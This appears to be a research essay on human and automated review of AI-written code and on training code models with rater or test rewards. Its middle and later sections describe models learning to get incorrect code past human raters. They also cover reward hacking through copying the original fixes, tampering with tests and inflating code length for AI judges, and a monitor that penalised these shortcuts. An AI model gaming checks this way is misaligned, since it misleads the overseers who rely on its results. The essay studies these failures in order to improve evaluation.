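A booking program has a race condition if it can check the number of seats for two customers before it records either booking. If one seat remains and both customers book at almost the same moment, the program may sell it twice. A test can pass thousands of times without revealing the error, because the error depends on a delay of a fraction of a second.

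There is little evidence on how often people notice race conditions. In Di Biase and colleagues' sample, reviewers caught four and missed five, which is too few to compare with other flaws.

### What reviews find in practice

Most of the problems reviewers report don't affect what the program does. Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009), in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, studied nine reviews at a software company, which produced 388 findings, and 23 by students, which produced 371. Participants read the code beforehand, then met to discuss it. The researchers counted as a finding anything the review team considered a departure from good quality.

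About 20% of the findings at the company and 13% of those among the students concerned errors in how the program worked. More than 70% in each group concerned maintainability, such as unclear names, missing comments and duplicated code. The rest were false alarms. *Modern Code Reviews in Open-source Projects* found a similar ratio of maintainability issues to functional ones, about 75 to 25, in more than 1,400 changes that developers made during review in two projects.

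These shares leave out the problems that reviewers missed. In Mäntylä and Lassenius's study, both groups had tested their code before the review, which must have removed some errors that an ordinary run would show. A rater can make sensible comments about names and layout without having checked the code's results.

The company's reviewers noticed some missing code, including incomplete features that wouldn't have worked in every situation. They also reported most of the errors in how one part of a program used another. Most of these reviewers worked on the same part of the product as the author, which may have helped, though the students' program was much smaller and had fewer such errors to find. Neither group reported any timing errors, because the code they reviewed didn't do several things at once.

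Reviewers rarely mention security. Di Biase and colleagues read 1,155 randomly chosen comments by Chromium reviewers, and only 11 raised a security problem.

### Which errors models produce

Gao and colleagues' survey covers 126 studies of bugs in AI-generated code, published up to June 2026. Functional bugs, which make a program do the wrong thing, appeared in 83% of the studies, and errors in logic or meaning were the most common type. Problems with reliability, speed or maintainability appeared in 59%, and syntax errors in 48%. These are percentages of studies, so a bug that occurs in one program out of a thousand counts as much as one that occurs in half of them. The survey also excludes studies that focus on security, which probably makes missing checks look rarer than they are.

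Many of the models in the survey are old. The GPT family appeared in 85% of the studies, and the survey's examples of faulty code come from models such as Codex, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The newest Claude model it lists is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025. The mix of errors has presumably shifted since then towards ones that are harder to see, because models and their tools now catch many of the easy ones by running the code.

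Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026), in *Unreliable in Practice?*, observed that generated code often omits basic checks on input or memory use. They analysed 86,726 programs, generated by seven models, that had all failed to compile or had crashed. Their collection excluded programs that ran smoothly but gave a wrong answer, so it provides little evidence about the errors most likely to survive a quick run.

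According to *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026), 4.5% of the agent-written changes that projects accepted needed a verified fix within 30 days, 1.62 times the rate for changes by people. The share with surviving errors is probably higher, because unnoticed bugs don't get fixed. Changes that later needed a fix differed little from the others in the information available when they were accepted.

The text of an agent's code change gives some indication of whether developers will modify it after accepting it. *Who Finishes the Job?* cites a model by Rahman and Shihab that makes this prediction by reading the changes. Given one change that developers modified and one they left alone, the model would rank them correctly about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

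*Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) applied an automatic checker to agents' bug fixes that projects had accepted. The checker found fewer bugs than other kinds of problem, but the bugs were disproportionately severe. Fixes that were accepted faster did not consistently have better code. Such a checker detects only the patterns in its rules, so it would pass `inspection_due`.

The existing evidence mostly concerns inserted bugs, code by human programmers or errors by older models, so it doesn't show which errors people miss most often in current models' code. It reasonably supports the view that missing checks are harder to notice than textbook mistakes, but the percentages could be quite different for today's code. To measure them, researchers would have to collect natural errors from current models, sort them by type and record how many reviewers noticed each one. Few studies have done this.

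### How review changes the mix

Suppose a model writes 100 faulty programs, 80 with an obvious fault and 20 with a subtle one. A reviewer who catches 90% of the obvious faults and 30% of the subtle ones will miss 8 obvious faults and 14 subtle ones.

| Faulty programs that remain | Obvious | Subtle | Subtle share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before review | 80 | 20 | 20% |
| After one reviewer | 8 | 14 | 64% |
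| After a second reviewer who misses faults independently | 0.8 | 9.8 | 92% |
| After a second reviewer who misses the same subtle faults | 0.8 | 14 | 95% |

Suppose 80% of faulty programs have obvious faults and 20% have subtle ones, and a reviewer misses 10% of the obvious faults and 70% of the subtle ones. The reviewer catches 78% of the faulty programs, but nearly two-thirds of those missed have subtle faults. In general, review multiplies the ratio of subtle to obvious faults by the miss rate for subtle faults divided by the miss rate for obvious ones. Here that is 0.7/0.1, or 7, so the ratio rises from 0.25 to 1.75.

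The miss rates that Braz and colleagues measured produce a smaller shift in the mix of errors. In the first review, participants missed 35% of the SQL injections and 79% of the unchecked negative numbers. If a project started with as many of one as the other, the unchecked negative numbers would make up 69% of the errors left after one review.

A better model can also make the same reviewer look worse. Suppose a new version produces only 20 programs with obvious faults but still 20 with subtle ones. The reviewer now catches 18 of the obvious faults and 6 of the subtle ones, or 60% of the total, despite being just as careful. Fewer faulty programs survive (16 instead of 22), but 14 of the 16 have subtle faults.

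### When a second reviewer helps

In this example, even a second reviewer who is as good as the first and misses faults independently catches only about 11 of the 22 remaining programs, or 52%, because the first reviewer has already removed most of the easy ones. If both reviewers miss the same subtle faults, the second catches only 7 of the 22, all with obvious faults.

Reviewers miss the same faults when some faults are harder than others for everyone. Let q be the chance that a reviewer catches a particular fault. If two reviewers work separately, the share of faults that both miss is

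(1 − average q)² + variance of q,

where the variance measures how much q differs from fault to fault. If every subtle fault has a 30% chance, two reviewers both miss 49% of them. If half of the faults have a 60% chance and the other half have none, the average is still 30%, but both reviewers miss 58%. A fault has no chance if noticing it takes a fact that neither reviewer knows, such as an unwritten company rule, and adding a third reviewer with the same background won't help.

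Readers can also differ a good deal in what they find. In NASA's Cleanroom project, the two readers overlapped on only 26% of the faults they found. If two equally good readers with that overlap found 100 faults between them, each would have found 63, and the second would have added 37 that the first missed.

The same numbers give a rough estimate of how many faults both readers missed. Each reader caught 26 of the 63 faults that the other caught, or 41%. If each caught 41% of all the faults, the code had about 153, and both readers missed 53 of them. The real number was probably higher, because a fault that one reader catches tends to be easier than average for another to catch.

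Field data on the number of reviewers are harder to interpret. Di Biase and colleagues found that 39 of the 71 caught flaws in their sample (55%) came up in reviews with more than two reviewers, and they treat this as early evidence that more reviewers help. But if about 55% of all Chromium reviews had more than two reviewers, the figure would show no benefit. Developers may also invite more people to review code that looks risky.

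Experience does not reliably predict who will make a good second reviewer. Thirty paid reviewers searched a website content management system for security flaws in an experiment described in the Berkeley dissertation *Towards Evidence-Based Assessment of Factors Contributing to the Introduction and Detection of Software Vulnerabilities*. They were not very effective overall, and some did much better than others, but neither experience nor education correlated with how well they did.

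Giving the second reviewer a different job may help more. Mäntylä and Lassenius suggest dividing reviews by type of error, so that one person looks for missing checks and faulty logic while another concentrates on how the code uses memory, files and other parts of the program, but they did not test this. The Berkeley dissertation has some evidence for combining methods. In nine programs that different teams had written to the same specification, reading the code and attacking the running program without seeing its code were complementary ways of finding vulnerabilities.

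## What happens when models are trained on raters' mistakes

Accepting a faulty program does more harm when the rater's verdict becomes training data, because training then rewards the model for the fault and makes it more likely to write similar programs. The damage depends largely on whether raters make mistakes at random or keep making the same ones.

### Random and consistent mistakes

Suppose raters get a fraction e of their verdicts wrong, regardless of what the program looks like. They then approve a fraction 1 − e of correct programs and e of incorrect ones. If e is 10%, they approve 90% of correct programs and 10% of incorrect ones, and if e is 30%, they approve 70% and 30%. As long as e is below 50%, correct programs still receive higher rewards on average, so training still pushes the model in the right direction. Progress slows as e rises, because telling a correct program from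 an incorrect one with the same reliability takes about nine times as many ratings at 30% as at 10%.

Random mistakes can still cause serious problems. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) says the model's developers preferred rewards that a program can check, partly because noise in a separate reward model could dominate the training signal.

Collecting more ratings doesn't correct mistakes that raters make consistently. If nearly every rater accepts `[[]] * n` as a way to make n separate lists, a thousand ratings will only confirm that raters like it, and the language model will learn to write it.

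Training can also raise the false acceptance rate without any rater becoming less careful. This happens if training removes obvious faults but leaves subtle ones, as with the improved model in the earlier example.

### What raises approval

Let p be the share of a model's programs that are correct, t the share of correct programs that raters accept, and f the share of incorrect programs that they accept. The share of all programs that raters approve is

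A = pt + (1 − p)f.

Suppose 30% of a model's programs are correct, and raters approve 80% of the correct programs and 30% of the incorrect ones. Overall approval is then 45%. If the share of correct programs rises to 40%, approval rises to 50%. Approval rises further, to 52%, if the model instead makes its incorrect programs convincing enough that raters approve 40% of them.

Suppose a fraction p of a model's programs are correct, and the checker approves correct programs at rate t and incorrect ones at rate f. Raising p by one percentage point raises the overall approval rate by t − f points, while raising f by one point raises it by 1 − p points. Raising f has the larger effect whenever p is below 1 − t + f, and this threshold is higher when the checker is worse at separating correct programs from incorrect ones.

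| Checker | Accepts correct | Accepts incorrect | A point of f is worth more when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters in the example | 80% | 30% | under 50% of programs are correct |
| Readers in Kaufman and colleagues' survey | 73.9% | 51.0% | under 77% are correct |
| A good set of tests (invented figures) | 100% | 5% | under 5% are correct |

The formula gives the value of each change but not how hard it is to learn. Solving a problem may be easier for a model to learn than producing a convincing wrong answer. The formula also suggests that the incentive to mislead shrinks as models improve, because they write fewer incorrect programs that a rater could wrongly approve.

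But the incentive remains on problems the model can't solve. Training typically compares several answers to the same request. If none is correct, p is 0 for that request and approval equals f, so training can only favour the wrong answer that raters find most acceptable. A model that solves 90% of its problems is still trained this way on the other 10%.

### An experiment with simulated and real raters

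Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens. They first trained DeepSeek-Coder-7B, a small code model, to imitate correct solutions from APPS, a collection of programming problems with an average of 34 unit tests each. They then trained it further with a reward meant to resemble human approval. They counted a program as correct only if it passed all the tests for its problem.

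The researchers had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they based the reward on how raters worked in a pilot study. Raters often wrote simple tests, 2.4 per program on average, and avoided complicated inputs. The researchers therefore rewarded the model when its program passed the two simplest APPS tests for the problem, those that the most programs from the original model had passed.

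This reward matched raters' verdicts fairly well, with a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.63 between one rater and another. The raters' verdicts correlated with actual correctness at only 0.49, so two easy tests predicted the verdicts better than correctness did.

Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, all with experience in Python, then judged the programs. The researchers had hired 20 and dropped those who were careless or seemed to be using ChatGPT. Raters had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. They didn't know which version of the model had written a program, and never saw the same problem twice. A correct verdict given with full confidence earned $9, and a wrong one $1.

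| | Before training with the reward | After |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect programs that raters accepted | 29.6% | 47.9% |
| Verdicts that were wrong | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Approval, the share of programs that raters accept, rose by 14.3 percentage points, while correctness barely improved. The raters' error rate, which counts the incorrect programs they accept and the correct ones they reject, also rose by about 14 points. Nearly all of the additional approvals must therefore have gone to incorrect programs.

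The researchers calculated the rise in false acceptance only from problems that both versions of the model had got wrong, so harder problems don't explain it. Raters also put at least as much effort into checking the trained model's programs. They spent an average of 558 seconds on them, compared with 540 on the original model's, and wrote slightly more tests. Both times are close to the ten-minute limit.

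Nine of the ten raters made more errors after the training. With so few raters, the increase is barely statistically significant (p = 0.049), so its exact size is uncertain.

Wen and colleagues also trained a version with a better reward, given only when a program passed all the APPS tests. This version wrote more correct programs, and false acceptance rose much less. The comparison, which covered 160 of the 250 problems in the main experiment, suggests that the incomplete reward caused most of the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

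### How the incorrect programs got through

One of the study's problems concerns a cinema where a ticket costs 25 roubles. Customers pay in turn with a note worth 25, 50 or 100, and the clerk starts with no change. The program must say whether the clerk can serve everyone in order. This invented solution, which is not from the study, shows how a wrong program can pass simple tests:

```python
def can_sell(notes):
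    cash = 0
    for note in notes:
        if note - 25 > cash:
            return "NO"
        cash = cash + 25
    return "YES"
```

| Customers' notes | Correct answer | Program's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 25, 25, 50, 50 | YES | YES |
| 25, 100 | NO | NO |
| 50, 25 | NO | NO |
| 25, 50, 50 | NO | YES |

The program tracks how much money the clerk has but not which notes. In the last row, the clerk gives the only 25 to the second customer and has only a 50 when the third customer needs change. If the reward depended only on the first two rows, this program would receive the same reward as a correct one.

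In the experiment, the trained model's incorrect programs sometimes passed all of the three to five tests a rater wrote, while the original model's incorrect programs typically failed the first. A program that passed the raters' tests was not necessarily closer to correct. For one problem, the original model's program passed 58.1% of the APPS tests, but its structure was so clear that raters could see it had missed a condition. The trained model's program passed only 32.6% of the APPS tests, but raters struggled to follow it, and it passed the three tests they wrote.

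The trained model's incorrect programs were generally harder to read. They had fewer helper functions (small named pieces that each do one job) and more branches and loops. Raters who couldn't follow the logic had to rely on their tests, and the model had been trained to pass that kind of check. The reward didn't account for readability, so it didn't discourage tangled code.

The programs also had fewer of the faults that raters looked for first. On the cinema problem, the original model's program checked the previous two customers with `b[i-1]` and `b[i-2]`. Raters rejected it because there is nobody before the first customer, so they expected the program to crash. They were right to be suspicious, but Python counts negative positions from the end of the list, so the program would check the last customers' notes instead of crashing there. The trained model's program had no such lines, and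 it passed five tests that raters wrote.

Training favoured programs that passed simple tests, and raters who relied on simple tests then accepted them. This can happen without the model having any idea of what raters think, although the paper's title says that models "learn to mislead".

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect incorrect programs automatically from the model's internal activity, but their method did little better than guessing. A similar method had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had trained to write faulty code on cue. As with human reviewers, success at detecting planted faults may be a poor predictor of success at detecting faults that arise naturally.

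### A challenge to the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the study's code and found problems not mentioned in the original paper. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but argue that the experiment's set-up was too unrealistic to show much about how strongly that incentive acts in ordinary training.

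The programming experiment cut off each problem description after 384 tokens, which Chandna and colleagues estimate removed part of the text in 30% to 35% of cases. A model that can't see the full rules may write complicated code to cover possibilities that the missing text might have mentioned. The model's answers were also limited to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged it to write dense programs. Either limit could explain some of the loss of readability.

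The flaws were more serious in the study's other task, which was to answer questions about long passages and argue for the answer. False acceptance on this task had risen from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. But neither reward model was given the passage, so each could score an argument only on how convincing it sounded. The language model was given only the beginning. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check the shortened passages, and it classified them as lacking the information needed to answer in about 86% to 88% of cases. In those cases, training could teach the model to argue more convincingly but not to work out the correct answer.

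Chandna and colleagues first reproduced the original training result for the second reward model, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. They then supplied the full passages, switched to a newer model that could read them, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, so the original finding did not hold under these conditions.

Supplying the full passages clearly made a large difference to accuracy, but their results don't support their conclusion that the missing text was entirely responsible for the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy. When they kept the new model and prompts but shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, yet that pattern didn't return. The change of model or prompts must therefore have mattered too.

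The critique casts less doubt on the programming result. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the programming training or have people judge any outputs, and they wrote that they would be somewhat surprised if the cut-off text explained most of the programming effect. Also, if the version trained to pass all the tests had the same length limits, which seems likely, those limits alone can't explain why false acceptance rose so much more with the two-test reward.

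When Chandna and colleagues first posted the critique, they included a response from the original researchers, who said that the flaws in the rewards were part of the design. The researchers described their trained models as "model organisms", which are models deliberately built with a problem so that it can be studied. They had not prompted the models to deceive people or rewarded them for doing so, and they argued that the gap between a flawed reward and real human judges was large enough to call the effect unintended. They also said that cutting off text is common in popular training software, and that companies with less computing power than the leading laboratories may still have to do it. They withheld the passages from the reward model to imitate raters who have no time to read them.

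This is a reasonable defence of the experiment as a demonstration, but it fits poorly with the paper's claim to have studied "a standard RLHF pipeline". That description is doubtful for programming even without the cut-off text, because the reward came from two tests rather than a model of human ratings. The experiment is good evidence that rewarding what raters check can make their verdicts less accurate. It doesn't show how often this happens when companies train on real ratings.

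### Rewards from running tests

Developers now train much of a model's coding ability by running the programs it writes and automatically checking the outcome, for example with unit tests. Researchers call this training with verifiable rewards. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training, distinguishes it from RLHF and other training on people's preferences.

Running code to score it takes a lot of infrastructure. The *Hunyuan-A13B Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that can handle 36 programming languages and run more than 1,000 programs at once. The system supplied rewards for the coding problems, which made up about a third of a training set of 150,000 problems.

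*The Verification Horizon*, by Alibaba's Qwen team, explains how to turn real software changes into training tasks. An automated system takes a change that fixed a known problem, separates the fix from its tests, and restores the code to its state before the fix. The tests must fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code, which confirms that they detect at least this problem. During training, the model tries to repair the old code and earns a reward if the tests pass.

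Tests have clear advantages over ratings. A program normally gets the same result each time it is tested, so tests avoid the random mistakes of a tired or hurried rater. Running another thousand programs costs little, and confident prose doesn't affect the results. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) goes further and says that a test suite can't be fooled, as long as its tests are well written.

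That condition is hard to meet. The faulty cinema program would pass a test suite containing only the first three rows of its table. The two-test reward in Wen and colleagues' experiment also came from running tests, and the model learned to earn it with incorrect programs. Training on test results therefore removes one source of consistent mistakes but adds another, because an incomplete test suite has the same gaps every time it runs.

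The effect of training also depends on how the reward counts tests. The *Hitchhiker's Guide* describes a reward equal to the fraction of tests passed. With all four rows as tests, the faulty cinema program would get 0.75 under this reward, and 0 under one that required every test to pass. Partial rewards give the model something to learn from on hard problems, but they also reward programs that work only on easy inputs.

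### How models exploit tests

Incomplete tests accept incorrect programs even when a model does nothing unusual. *CodeMidas* (2026) cites *EvalPlus* and *PatchDiff*. *EvalPlus* found faults in generated programs by adding tests missing from the original suites. *PatchDiff* found incorrect changes that had passed the tests of SWE-bench, a popular benchmark for repairing real software.

Tests can also reject correct programs. The Qwen team found tasks whose tests checked something unrelated to the request, or expected the program to reproduce a spelling mistake. Some instructions referred to private conversations that the model couldn't see. The team built an AI judge to remove such tasks. Using the remaining tasks improved results on two benchmarks and left them about the same on a third.

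A model that can explore files and use the internet can also pass by finding the original fix online, looking through the project's history, or changing the tests. The Qwen team had already removed later changes from the project histories and blocked internet access for tasks that didn't need it, but the model still retrieved parts of the solution in 4.3% of its attempts. Those attempts passed the tests 72% of the time, compared with 60% overall. Attempts in which it tampered with the tests had a lower pass rate.

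The team then added a monitor that examined the model's actions during training and reduced the reward for suspicious ones. An AI reviewer regularly looked for new shortcuts and added them to the monitor's list. These are the averages over three versions of SWE-bench, with the first row calculated from the other two:

| | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 68.8% | 61.1% |
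| Passed without a flagged shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with a flagged shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |

A developer who looked only at the tests would have picked the model trained without the monitor. As with human approval, the danger is that the score rises while the ability it is supposed to measure does not improve.

Unlike the other kind of exploitation, copying the original fix may produce correct code. The test results can then be accurate about the program but misleading about whether the model could have solved the problem itself. The model will probably fail on a new problem with no fix to copy.

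The figures may make the monitor look somewhat more effective than it was, because the same monitor supplied the penalties during training and counted the shortcuts afterwards. A shortcut it couldn't detect would have counted as a clean pass. Still, the rise in clean passes is large, and the team also saw clean performance collapse late in training without a monitor.

### What people's judgments are still used for

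Two programs can pass the same tests and still differ in quality. *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (2026) points out that one may follow the project's conventions while another adds needless complexity or changes code that the user didn't ask about. It proposes having an AI grader rank the solutions that pass, so that better ones receive higher rewards. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) from Cursor, which makes a code editor, says that in addition to rewarding correctness, the company rewards coding style and communication, and penalizes habits such as making a to-do list and leaving it unfinished. When new habits appeared during training, such as putting long passages of reasoning into code comments, Cursor added rewards to correct them.

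Human ratings influence training through reward models, sometimes long after people gave them. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published training recipe, includes a stage of RLHF that uses an existing reward model to score fresh answers, with no new human labels. Reusing a reward model saves money, but any mistakes it learned from raters carry over into the new model. The choice of prompts also matters, since training on one unfiltered set of general conversation prompts noticeably harmed the model's other abilities, especially coding.

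The Qwen team instead trains directly on the engineers' labelled conversations with a coding assistant, described earlier, making responses the engineers approved of more likely and those they rejected less likely. The team argues that a fixed reward model would capture the engineers' wishes too crudely, and that a stronger language model would learn to exploit the difference.

The conversations contain 535,737 labelled exchanges. Excluding the opening requests, 76.6% of the engineers' reactions were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. Of the negative reactions, 56.6% concerned faulty execution and 21.1% misunderstood requests. On a private benchmark of software tasks, a model trained with these reactions solved 28.1%, compared with 14.8% for one trained on the same kind of conversations without the reactions. On the public SWE-bench Verified, the figures were 59.8% and 54.2%.

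These gains show that people's reactions contain useful information about code, even though the engineers must have missed some faults. The experiment didn't compare the engineers' reactions with strangers' ratings, so it can't show how much having a stake in the code helped.

For websites and other visual work, the Qwen team also asks people to evaluate the result. It found that evaluators agreed more when they had written criteria, partly because the criteria made them less likely to prefer designs that looked impressive but didn't work. People can't judge every attempt during training, so AI judges apply similar criteria.

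An AI judge that mainly reads can have the same weakness as a human reader. When the Qwen team rewarded models using judges that looked at source code or still images of a page, the models learned to write increasingly long code, which raised their scores. Code did not grow this way when the judge also clicked buttons, filled in forms and checked the results, and the model trained with that judge scored higher on new tasks.

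The team had similar trouble with an AI judge that graded whole software projects. At first, the judge often read the code without running it and passed programs that looked plausible but were wrong. Telling it to run tests was not enough, because it tested single functions and missed projects that didn't work as a whole. Sometimes it repaired the code before grading it. More detailed instructions helped up to a point, but the longest instructions made most of its results worse.
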